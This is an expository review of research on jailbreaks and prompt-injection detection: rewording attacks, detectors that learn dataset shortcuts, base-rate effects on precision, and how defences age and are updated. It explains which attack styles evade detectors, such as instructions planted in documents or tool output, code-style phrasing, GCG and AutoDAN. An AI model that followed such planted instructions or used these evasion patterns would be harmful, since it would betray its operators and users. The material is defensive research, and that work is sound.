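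The multiple-choice check, in which GPT-4o matched each finished prompt to its request, is more useful. The researchers had reason to worry that rewriting had changed the requests. When they sorted 1,500 WildJailbreak prompts by topic, few fell into the most sensitive categories, such as child exploitation, and they suspect that free rewriting makes such requests milder. The same check on fixed templates, which contain the request word for word, would have shown how many of the wrong matches came from the rewriting rather than from GPT-4o misreading the prompt.

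### When a rewording changes the request

A new wording of an attack can keep the topic but lose the harm. Suppose the soup chatbot must never write fake bad reviews of the inn across the road. A customer asks instead how people used to write fake reviews of inns, and gets a paragraph on the history of the practice. The chatbot did nothing wrong, because the customer has no review to post. A study that scored this answer as a jailbreak would wrongly count a sensible distinction as a failure to generalise.

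The objection is much weaker when the forbidden output is information. If the customer asks how the kitchen made its leek soup last winter, a full answer reveals the recipe regardless of tense. This may be why the past-tense attack worked well on general knowledge but less well on requests for specific pieces of writing, such as a poem praising a particular event. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing what an answer must provide can remove the refusal, so a rewording that also changes the requested output doesn't test the effect of phrasing alone.

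One control is to judge the answer against the original request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this and counted an attack as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer full marks, so vague historical answers should have failed. But GPT-4 judged attacks on GPT-4o successful for 88% of requests, compared with 65% when Llama 3 was the judge, and the paper reports no human check of which figure is more accurate. The researchers say that many of the o1 models' answers were "dual-use", such as general advice on writing an article when the request was for the article itself. The success rates of 84% and 78% for those models therefore probably overstate the harm.

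Klerings and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve the meaning and inspected samples by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if WildGuard, a classifier, labeled the answer both compliant and harmful. WildGuard agreed with human labels on 110 of 120 answers. In nine of the ten disagreements, it labeled an answer a refusal when a person had labeled it compliant, so it seems to undercount successful attacks.

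They also put 100 harmless requests on similar topics through the same seven rewordings. Gemma 2 2B refused 25 of them when they were phrased as commands but only 8 when they were phrased in the conditional. Rewording couldn't have removed any real harm from these requests, so the drop suggests that the form itself affects refusal, although rewording could also have made some of them look less suspicious.

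Evidence from inside the models supports this. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations to tell harmful commands from harmless ones was right about 70% of the time, and did about as well on the other forms. If rewording had made the requests harmless, its accuracy should have dropped. When the team strengthened a feature in Gemma's activations that responds to commands, the model refused every harmful rewording it had previously answered. It also refused about half or more of the harmless ones, so this feature pushes towards refusal in general.

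For SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues had people label answers to the reworded prompts, and noticed that persuasion sometimes produced a list that looked helpful but did not do what the request asked. They trained their judge on those labels, so it should catch many such cases. But the benchmark has no harmless requests to match its 20 variations, so it can't show whether a persuasive argument weakens refusal of harmful requests in particular or makes a model more willing to answer anything.

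## Detectors trained on collections of attacks

A detector in front of a chatbot may catch a reworded attack that the chatbot itself would answer. But developers usually train detectors on collections of attacks, and a detector can learn features of a collection that have little to do with attacks.

### From labelled prompts to a score

Each training prompt has a label y, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt. The detector gives the prompt a score s between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the detector to reduce this loss:

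L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)]

An attack that scores 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, and so does a harmless prompt that scores 0.99. Like the loss in refusal training, this loss depends only on the listed prompts.

The operator then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every prompt that scores at or above it. One common method is to score a sample of harmless prompts and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them. The false positive rate will stay near 1% only if later harmless prompts resemble that sample.

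Researchers often compare detectors by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

### When the source gives away the label

Many public datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. Suppose the soup chain takes its harmless examples from customers' emails and its attacks from a jailbreak forum. If every email starts with "Dear" and no forum post does, a detector could separate the two perfectly by looking for that word. It would let through an attack that starts with "Dear" and flag a customer's question about opening hours that doesn't. Testing on a random split of the same data wouldn't reveal the problem, because "Dear" would also separate the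 emails from the forum posts in the test set.

To measure the effect, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. He works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. For most tests he merged two similar datasets, which left six datasets with only malicious prompts, five with only harmless ones and six with both.

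His detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations instead of the text. The main one takes the activations from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score.

In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher divides the prompts into five parts, each containing prompts from every dataset, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The probe's AUC was 0.996. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. If an attack and a harmless prompt are paired at random, the harmless prompt outscored the attack in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in the first test and about 88 in the second.

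Some of that fall may be an artefact. The second AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing on each. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. Six of them came with official test sets, which allow a comparison:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
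| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Office emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small gaps in the last two rows mean little. The probe flagged 17.4% of the ordinary office emails in Enron when it had not trained on that dataset, compared with 0.8% when it had. This is probably because most of the other emails in the collection came from prompt-injection datasets, so without Enron, most of the emails the probe trained on carried attacks.

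The Mosscap result is harder to interpret because Mosscap was the collection's main source of password-extraction attacks, so leaving it out removed a kind of attack as well as a source. Single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five of the datasets that contained both classes.

Probes on three other models also had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation. When datasets were left out of training, the AUC fell to 0.920 on Gemma 3 27B, 0.845 on Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.829 on Qwen 3.5 2B. Probes could differ greatly on the same dataset. InjecAgent is a set of instructions planted in the output of software tools. When it was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen 3.5 2B probe caught none.

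### Looking for shortcut features

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. He trained a probe on these features and checked how each feature's weight changed when he removed a dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, its retention is:

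rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Suppose a feature that responds to nautical words has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 0.1 when the probe is trained without the dataset that contains the ship's-cook scenes. Its retention is then 0.05. A feature that responds to requests for secret recipes might keep a weight near 2.0 whichever dataset is missing, so its retention would be close to 1. Negative retention means that the feature counted as evidence of an attack in one probe and as evidence against one in another.

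With a cut-off of 0.5, Fomin classed 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (14 features) and 44% on Gemma as shortcuts. The share on Llama rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so a simple comparison of frequencies would have made them look useful.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, however. A feature that responds to requests for passwords could lose its weight when the probe is trained without Mosscap only because few other datasets include that attack. Mosscap accounts for more of the supposed shortcuts than any other dataset.

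Another classifier, trained to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the raw activations. The information needed for shortcuts was therefore available to the probes. But when Fomin removed the 14 suspect features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. He doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

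Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and penalising the detector for using information that identifies the dataset. None improved the overall result by more than 0.7 percentage points. The worst, which removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset, lowered it by 1.75 points. This remedy improved detection by 21 points on one set of malicious emails but reduced it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so some of the directions that identify the dataset probably also help to identify attacks. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better tuning might make one of them work.

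The study also compares the probe with released detectors. His employer's business matters more here because the comparison favours the kind of detector he built. At a threshold of 0.9, the probe caught 53% of planted instructions and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard caught 27% and flagged 3.0%, but it caught 97% of plain harmful requests, compared with 65% for the probe. Leave-one-dataset-out testing covers only fixed attacks, not drift over months or attackers who target a particular detector.

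### Which changes cause which errors

Accuracy combines missed attacks and false positives, although different changes in the input may cause each. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the two separately for prompt-injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, and a simple word-count classifier on the same 27,093 prompts. On ordinary test prompts, DeBERTa caught 98.4% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%.

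The clearest rise in missed attacks was for those phrased in the language of code. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of these, compared with over 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language. It rarely flagged harmless code. The word-count classifier still caught 91.6% of the code attacks, so not every detector trained on this collection has this weakness.

On legal text, by contrast, both detectors still caught nearly all the attacks but flagged about a quarter of harmless texts from the European Court of Human Rights. DistilBERT's average is unreliable because its false-positive rate varied widely between five training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

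All three detectors also raised many false alarms on harmless prompts about security. On prompts from public collections, the false positive rate was 31% for DeBERTa and 46% for the other two. Two people checked a sample of 200 test prompts and agreed on all but one about whether it was harmless, so poor labels don't explain these rates. The word-count classifier gave high weights to words such as "disregard", "internal" and "instructions". It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help in making a legal research tool resistant to hijacking.

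DeBERTa flagged more harmless security prompts after Shire and Kim reformatted them. It flagged 72% when they wrapped the prompts in a data format, 80% when they padded them with other text, and 92% when they added an opening that looked like system instructions. The last change may have altered what some of the prompts meant, and nobody relabelled them afterwards.

One way to reduce false positives is to train detectors on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts, which they had written themselves. DeBERTa's false positive rate dropped from 48% to 0.1% on test prompts written in the same way, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. DistilBERT's rate on the public prompts fell from 46% to 39%, though the change varied too much between training runs to be reliable. Results with pools of 100 to 419 examples gave no sign that a bigger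 pool would help. Training on a fixed library of harmless prompts can thus generalize as poorly as training on a fixed library of attacks. The researchers did not try training on examples closer to the public prompts, which might work better.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Operators can send borderline scores to a person or a slower check, but this helps only if the detector's mistakes get borderline scores. In one of DeBERTa's training runs, 32% of the harmless security prompts scored at least 0.9 and 63% scored at most 0.1, so raising the threshold slightly would remove few false alarms. Shire and Kim tried every threshold and found none that kept overall performance on ordinary test prompts high while flagging at most 10% of the public security prompts.

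Missed attacks can have equally misleading scores. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors, one from the security company ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a dataset of direct injections, which users type themselves, and then kept fixed for other kinds of attack. The table gives the share of attacks missed, with the false positive rate in the last row.

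| Test prompts | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Documents with planted scams or misinformation | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Documents with planted instructions that change the task | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks | 46% | 19% | 13% |

The detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in the dataset used to set their thresholds, so only part of the failure comes from the shift. Jailbreaks were easier to detect, probably because they resembled the detectors' training data. Instructions with no harmful content, such as an order to answer in another language, were the hardest to detect. ProtectAI's average score for such instructions was 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside an ordinary document. Neutral filler of the same length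 did not lower the score, so length wasn't the cause.

The missed attacks scored close to zero, with averages between 0.001 and 0.007 across the tests. Biswas defines "severity" as the average of 1 − p over missed attacks, where p is the score, and finds that it was at least 0.99 in every test with enough misses to measure it. Severity had to be high because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, and an attack was missed only if it scored below the threshold. Still, an operator who saw these scores would have no reason to review the prompts. The missed attacks worked on two small open models about as often as the detected ones.

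A detector's scores are calibrated if they match the actual frequency of attacks, so that about 2% of inputs that score 0.02 are attacks. On the documents with planted scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.06 across all inputs, but Biswas reports an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone.

These two figures can differ so much because only 60 of the 838 documents, or 7.2%, contained attacks. A useless detector that gave every document a score of 0.072 would therefore have no calibration error overall, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.93. The overall figure doesn't show whether a detector catches attacks. The attack-only figure reflects this, but it measures how far below 1 the attacks score, which is not quite the same as calibration.

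Changing a detector's threshold can't always make it separate attacks from harmless documents. On the planted instructions that change the task, ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.42, which means it gave a harmless document a higher score than an attack more often than not. All the planted instructions came from one benchmark, so the results may differ on others.

### A detector trained without jailbreaks

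A detector may not need training on collected attacks to detect new ones. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, trained a detector called SALO on about 5,500 ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. They removed prompts marked as jailbreaks, then tested the detector on three kinds of attack kept out of training.

The design came from an experiment on where a model starts to form a refusal. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed in one key word, which made one harmful and the other harmless. As the model processed the harmless prompt, they copied in activations from the harmful one, a small region at a time, and checked whether the model now refused. The effect was strong at the harmful word and the words just after it, in the middle layers. It was weaker at the end of the prompt, where many probes read activations.

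In these models, each token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. If a customer asks for the leek soup recipe and then adds a string of nonsense, the nonsense can change the chatbot's answer but not the activations it computed while reading the request. SALO looks for the strongest signs of refusal across all the words and a range of middle layers, so it may find traces that have faded by the end of the prompt. It caught the following shares of attacks:

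| Test prompts | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| GCG, which adds an optimised string | 88.3% | 96.5% | 85.4% |
| AutoDAN, which generates jailbreaks in ordinary prose | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% |

The second row adds little to the first, because the request is unchanged and text after it can't alter its activations. AutoDAN is a better test of generalisation, since text placed before a request can change how the model processes it. A simple probe also caught about 99% of AutoDAN attacks on Qwen and Llama but only 32% on Mistral, so SALO's design made a large difference on one of the three models.

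These results come with a high false positive rate. Hu and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. They expect far fewer false alarms in normal use but report no measurement. SALO also needs access to the model's activations, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

More fundamentally, SALO is limited because it depends on the model recognising harm. The researchers warn that it may miss encoded requests that the model can't read. It may also struggle with persuasive prompts that make a model represent a harmful request as harmless. A planted email that asks an assistant for sales figures may leave no trace of refusal, because the request would be harmless if it came from the assistant's owner. SALO is therefore evidence that a detector can generalise to new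 jailbreak templates around plainly harmful requests, but not evidence that it can detect prompt injections.

### What a 1% false positive rate means

Even without any shift, a detector that does well on a benchmark can produce mostly false alarms in use, because attacks are much rarer there. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is:

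precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The table applies this to 100,000 prompts and a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

About half of the prompts in both Fomin's collection and the main *PIDS-Bench* test set are attacks, as in the top row. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%. Shire and Kim calculated that, at this attack rate, their own DeBERTa detector would have a precision of 7.0% and their DistilBERT detector 3.8%.

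Unfamiliar harmless text makes this much worse. The probe that had not trained on Enron had a 17.4% false positive rate. At that rate, 100,000 emails that included 100 attacks would produce about 17,400 false alarms. Even if the probe caught every attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the operator does with flagged prompts. If the soup chain blocks them all, it turns away 999 honest customers to stop 90 attackers. If it sends them to a second, slower detector, that detector has to check only 1.1% of the traffic. If the second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 81 attacks and about 10 harmless prompts would remain flagged, a precision of 89%. But two detectors trained on the same datasets may have learned the same shortcuts, and the second would then repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

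## How defences age, and how they are updated

A detector that nobody changes gives the same prompt the same score every time, yet it can miss a larger share of attacks each month. Suppose the soup chain's detector misses 1% of ship's-cook scenes and 30% of innkeeper's letters. If 95% of January's attackers use the cook and the rest use the innkeeper, it misses about 2.5% of all attacks. If 60% use the innkeeper by December, it misses about 18%. In general:

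miss rate in month t = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the fixed share of attacks using template j that the detector misses, and wⱼ(t), which changes over time, is that template's share of all attacks in month t.

Defences cause some of this change. When developers train their models on known jailbreaks, those jailbreaks stop working and attackers move to others. Malware detectors age in a similar way. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that keeping a detector up to date and making it resist a deliberate attacker were largely separate problems.

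### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues built a dataset to measure how defences age, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of just 76 templates from JailbreakChat. The researchers took the templates' vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and estimated the counts for the days in between.

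They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw had an equal chance of representing a novice, who picks from the well-known templates, or an experienced user, who follows the latest ones. If vᵢ is the net vote for template i and vᵢ′ is the rate at which that vote is rising, the chances of picking it are:

novice: vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

experienced user: vᵢ′ / Σⱼ vⱼ′

Negative values count as zero. Suppose the cook's scene has 300 votes and is gaining none, while the innkeeper's letter has 100 votes and is gaining 20 a day. A novice picks the cook's scene three times in four, and an experienced user always picks the innkeeper's letter.

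The other 900 or so jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection. Most of the jailbreaks had no payload, so the researchers gave each of these a different harmful request, which stops a detector from scoring well by memorising requests. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, where the researchers found and relabelled 54 hidden jailbreaks. Because the attacks and the harmless prompts come mostly from different sources, a detector may partly be recognising the source.

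### A detector fixed after the first month

The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the other nine. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% by the last month. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% that month.

Averaged over the whole test, the defence missed 4.2% of attacks at the 0.1% false positive rate. A steady rise in the miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% would have averaged about 2.9%, so much of the increase may have come early. But the average is uncertain by two percentage points either way, which is too much to determine when the increase happened.

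The rise may also depend on very few templates. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly over the ten months, the last month had about 390, and 5.5% of those is about 21 prompts, which could all come from two or three unfamiliar templates.

It is also unclear how well the simulation matches the real speed of change. JailbreakChat took no new prompts after May 2023, so later changes in that part of the data reflect votes for existing templates. The researchers ignored each template's votes before its peak day, which can make an old template look new. Votes may be a poor measure of how often a template is used, since people can paste it in without voting for it.

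Finally, the attacks are single messages from 2023, written by people assumed not to be trying to evade the detector. The result shows that a detector can become less effective even when nobody targets it, but not how quickly that would happen in 2026.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

One way to keep a detector up to date is to have people label each week's prompts and retrain it on them, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried having the detector label the prompts instead. People label only the prompts from the initial period. Each week after that, the current version labels the new prompts as attacks or harmless, and the researchers train the next version on everything collected so far.

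This can work if attacks change gradually. A detector trained on the ship's cook may still give a high score to a scene with a ship's steward. Once that scene is in the training set as an attack, the next version of the detector may flag a steward in an inn, and the one after that an innkeeper. But if the first new attack is a request in Faroese, the detector may label it harmless, and retraining on that label then reinforces the mistake.

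With a month of human labels at the start, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as weekly retraining on human ones. Either way, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With only a week of human labels, the method was much less reliable:

| Human labels at the start | Retraining on own labels | Missed at 1% false positive rate | Missed at a lower false positive rate |
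|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Never | 2.0% | 4.2% (at 0.1%) |
| One month | Weekly | 0.2% | 0.3% (at 0.1%) |
| One week | Never | 2.0% | 4.5% (at 0.3%) |
| One week | Weekly | 2.5% | 2.7% (at 0.3%) |
| One week | Monthly | 3.3% | 4.4% (at 0.3%) |
| One week | Every two months | 3.7% | 4.5% (at 0.3%) |

At a false positive rate of 1%, all three retrained detectors that started from one week of labels did worse than the one that was never retrained. Human labels would have prevented this, since with them the miss rate at the same false positive rate stayed between 0.2% and 0.3%, however often the team retrained.

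Trying to save money on retraining had a similar effect. When the researchers kept only the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least certain about, it missed 2.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than with no retraining. They also tried a cheaper design that trains only a final classification layer. Its miss rate at that false positive rate rose from 3.6% without retraining to 4.4% after retraining on its own labels, but fell to 0.1% with human labels.

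The team repeated only the main comparison, so small differences in the other results may be due to chance. Still, these failures suggest that an operator should occasionally have people label a sample, because the operator can't tell from a detector's own labels whether it is reinforcing its mistakes.

### Testing a suspected template with other payloads

Piet and colleagues built a second system, which they call active monitoring, to catch attacks unlike any in the training data. It looks for what a jailbreak does, whatever its wording, and needs no training on labelled attacks.

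The monitor ignores every prompt whose answer passes OpenAI's moderation filter. For the rest, GPT-4o mini separates the template from the payload, correctly in 95% of cases. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral 7B, a small open model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

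For the soup chatbot, the monitor would replace the leek question in the suspicious scene with requests for ten other secret recipes. It would count only different recipes, because some prompts work for just one request. A long story about leeks might yield the leek recipe ten times, whatever question comes at the end, and that would count as one.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 18.5% of all attempted jailbreaks. Many of its false alarms came from harmless prompts with words such as "wound" or from harmful requests that Mistral tends to answer without a jailbreak.

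The monitor was more useful against AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks absent from the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it missed 49% of AutoDAN's and 21% of GCG's, while the detector retrained weekly missed 90% and 86%. The monitor ran at its usual threshold, with a false positive rate of about 1%, but the researchers don't give the detector's false positive rate for this comparison.

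The two systems can also work together. When the monitor checked every prompt that the detector had let through, the share of jailbreaks missed fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%.

Because the monitor waits for a harmful answer, it can't stop the first successful use of a template unless the operator holds answers back while the monitor runs. It can also miss a template that works on the operator's model but not on Mistral. The experiments don't test this case because they also used Mistral as the model under attack.

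### Updating from a few examples

A single example of a new attack may be enough to start updating a defence. Peng and colleagues proposed updating defences this way in 2024, instead of trying to build one that resists every attack from the start. They assume that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak, but only after the model has answered.

A language model first turns the example into many. It summarises the strategy in the example and then writes a prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation, and they used the results in five defences:

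- A language model writes text-matching patterns that block the known attacks and their imitations.
- The developer fine-tunes an existing filter, Llama Guard 2, on the attacks, the imitations and harmless prompts.
- A simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings.
- The filter stays unchanged but sees the five most similar known attacks beside each new prompt.
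- A language model writes a protective text, which the system adds to the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning the filter worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the average ASR by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the original versions of the strategies and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on altered ones. The researchers set the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before the update.

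Text matching also achieved a more than 15-fold reduction on the original versions, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered ones, as one would expect of a defence that depends on particular strings.

The altered versions were sometimes very close to the originals. One strategy fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers, and its altered version simply used more examples. Another hides the request in a document for the model to complete, and its altered version replaced a table or computer program with a paragraph. A third works up to the request over several messages, and its altered version encoded those messages, a bigger change because it adds a second tactic. The 15-fold reduction is an average over both easy and hard alterations.

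When the researchers trained the filter on only the one real example, repeated until the training set was as large as before, the average ASR over both sets of attacks was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. The size of the model that wrote the imitations mattered less than having them. Going from the weakest to the strongest of these models, which ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters, cut the ASR by about 40%.

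An attacker may be able to exploit the update process. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that corrupting a small part of the material used in an update can make the filter block harmless prompts.

### Noticing that an attack is new

The developer still has to find the first example of a new attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looks for prompts that differ from the detector's training data. The researchers were working with Transurban, a toll-road company with a new chatbot. In a preliminary test, Meta's Llama Guard caught 72 of 100 plain harmful requests, but only 12 to 50 of the same requests when they were disguised, depending on which of three kinds of jailbreak was used.

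Their detector, a small version of GPT-2, turns each prompt into a list of numbers f(x). It then calculates a distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here μ is the average for the class, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction. A difference from the average counts for more in a direction where the training prompts hardly vary. If a prompt is far from both averages, the system flags it as unfamiliar and uses it to update a small part of the detector.

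This flagged 95.5% of the test jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the flagged prompts were jailbreaks. That second figure would be lower in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer. The training also used some jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input, which may have made others easier to flag.

The detector usually reached its best performance on a new attack after two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. An update can make a model forget what it learned earlier, so an old attack might work again, but Yang and colleagues found that performance on familiar prompts varied by only 0.4% either way across the updates.

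Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for novelty in a series of attack prompts instead of in each one. For every known attack method k, they compare a new prompt x with nₖ stored prompts made by that method:

pₖ(x) = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as unusual as x) / (nₖ + 1)

A prompt is "unusual" for a method if the model's activations on it are far from the average for that method's prompts. If a method has 99 stored prompts and none is as unusual as x, then pₖ is 0.01, which is evidence that x did not come from that method. The system averages −log pₖ over the last ten prompts and keeps the result for the method that fits best. It raises an alarm if that result stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

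This version detected 45.8% of unseen methods. Another version, which uses the whole history of the series, detected 64.8%, but older prompts can still affect its decisions after the attacker changes method. When added to an existing defence, each version flagged a further 7 to 10% of the attacks that would originally have succeeded.

Both versions work best when many prompts in a row come from the same new method. If a thousand customers each try the same new template once, the operator would have to pool their prompts to see the pattern. Someone who succeeds on the first attempt will get the answer before there is enough evidence to detect the method.

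### Updates in use and during an attack

A commercial version of this process has been running since April 2026 at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the process updates the company's filter, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless, and check the labels. The system also tests the current filter on these prompts and adjusts the mix to correct the filter's mistakes, such as blocking too much.

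When a filter is trained to block a new kind of jailbreak, the harmless half of the training examples uses the same style as the attacks, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the style itself.

The system also handles new subjects in ordinary language, such as requests that facilitate gambling. A search for strange wording would miss these, so the software looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. Staff then decide whether each group is harmful. These cases are outside Piet and colleagues' definition of drift, which assumes that the correct label for a prompt never changes. A new law that forbids something changes the correct label and makes the detector's old training data wrong.

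Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. These figures are Sangfor's own, and its employees co-wrote the paper.

Some defences update during an attack, while the attacker is still revising a rejected prompt. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence in which a small model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. When the chatbot refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make refusal more likely for similar prompts.

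The attacker's prompts are all alike, so training on them could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, the researchers split each update g into a part in the direction of earlier updates, g∥, and a part in new directions, g⊥. They then shrink the first part:

g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

With λ at 0.01, repeated lessons have a hundredth of their normal effect. In one set of tests, AutoDAN attacks succeeded 67% of the time with no defence, 40% with a fixed rewriter and 23% with the updating one.

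As with self-labelled retraining, the system learns from its own judgments. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a question about scrubbing pots, the rewriter trains on that mistake. The researchers mix in earlier examples, both harmful and harmless, to limit the damage from such mistakes. In their tests, the system also improved answers to harmless prompts.

### Vassilev's argument that no fixed defence is complete

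All these methods assume there will be more attacks to learn from. Vassilev (2025), of NIST, goes further in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* and argues that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that defeats it. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

His proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. It starts from the fact that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. Now take a large number n and, for a forbidden prompt x, consider this statement:

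"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose a checker could prove, for some prompt, that no program shorter than n bits outputs it. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until it finds such a proof, and then outputs that prompt. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is a million, storing it takes only about 20 bits, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. Its output would then contradict the proof, so the checker can never prove the statement for such an n, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

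Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The checker can't prove how long a program must be to output a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without that proof. A filter that blocks everything is a finite guardrail, and no prompt gets past it. Transurban's old customer assistant, which Yang and colleagues describe, is a more useful example. It offered fixed menus with fixed replies, so no customer could get an unsafe reply from it.

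Vassilev gives a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. One case in its proof has a similar problem. In that case, the statement about program length is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's inability to prove it as a limitation, although a checker should not be able to prove a false statement.

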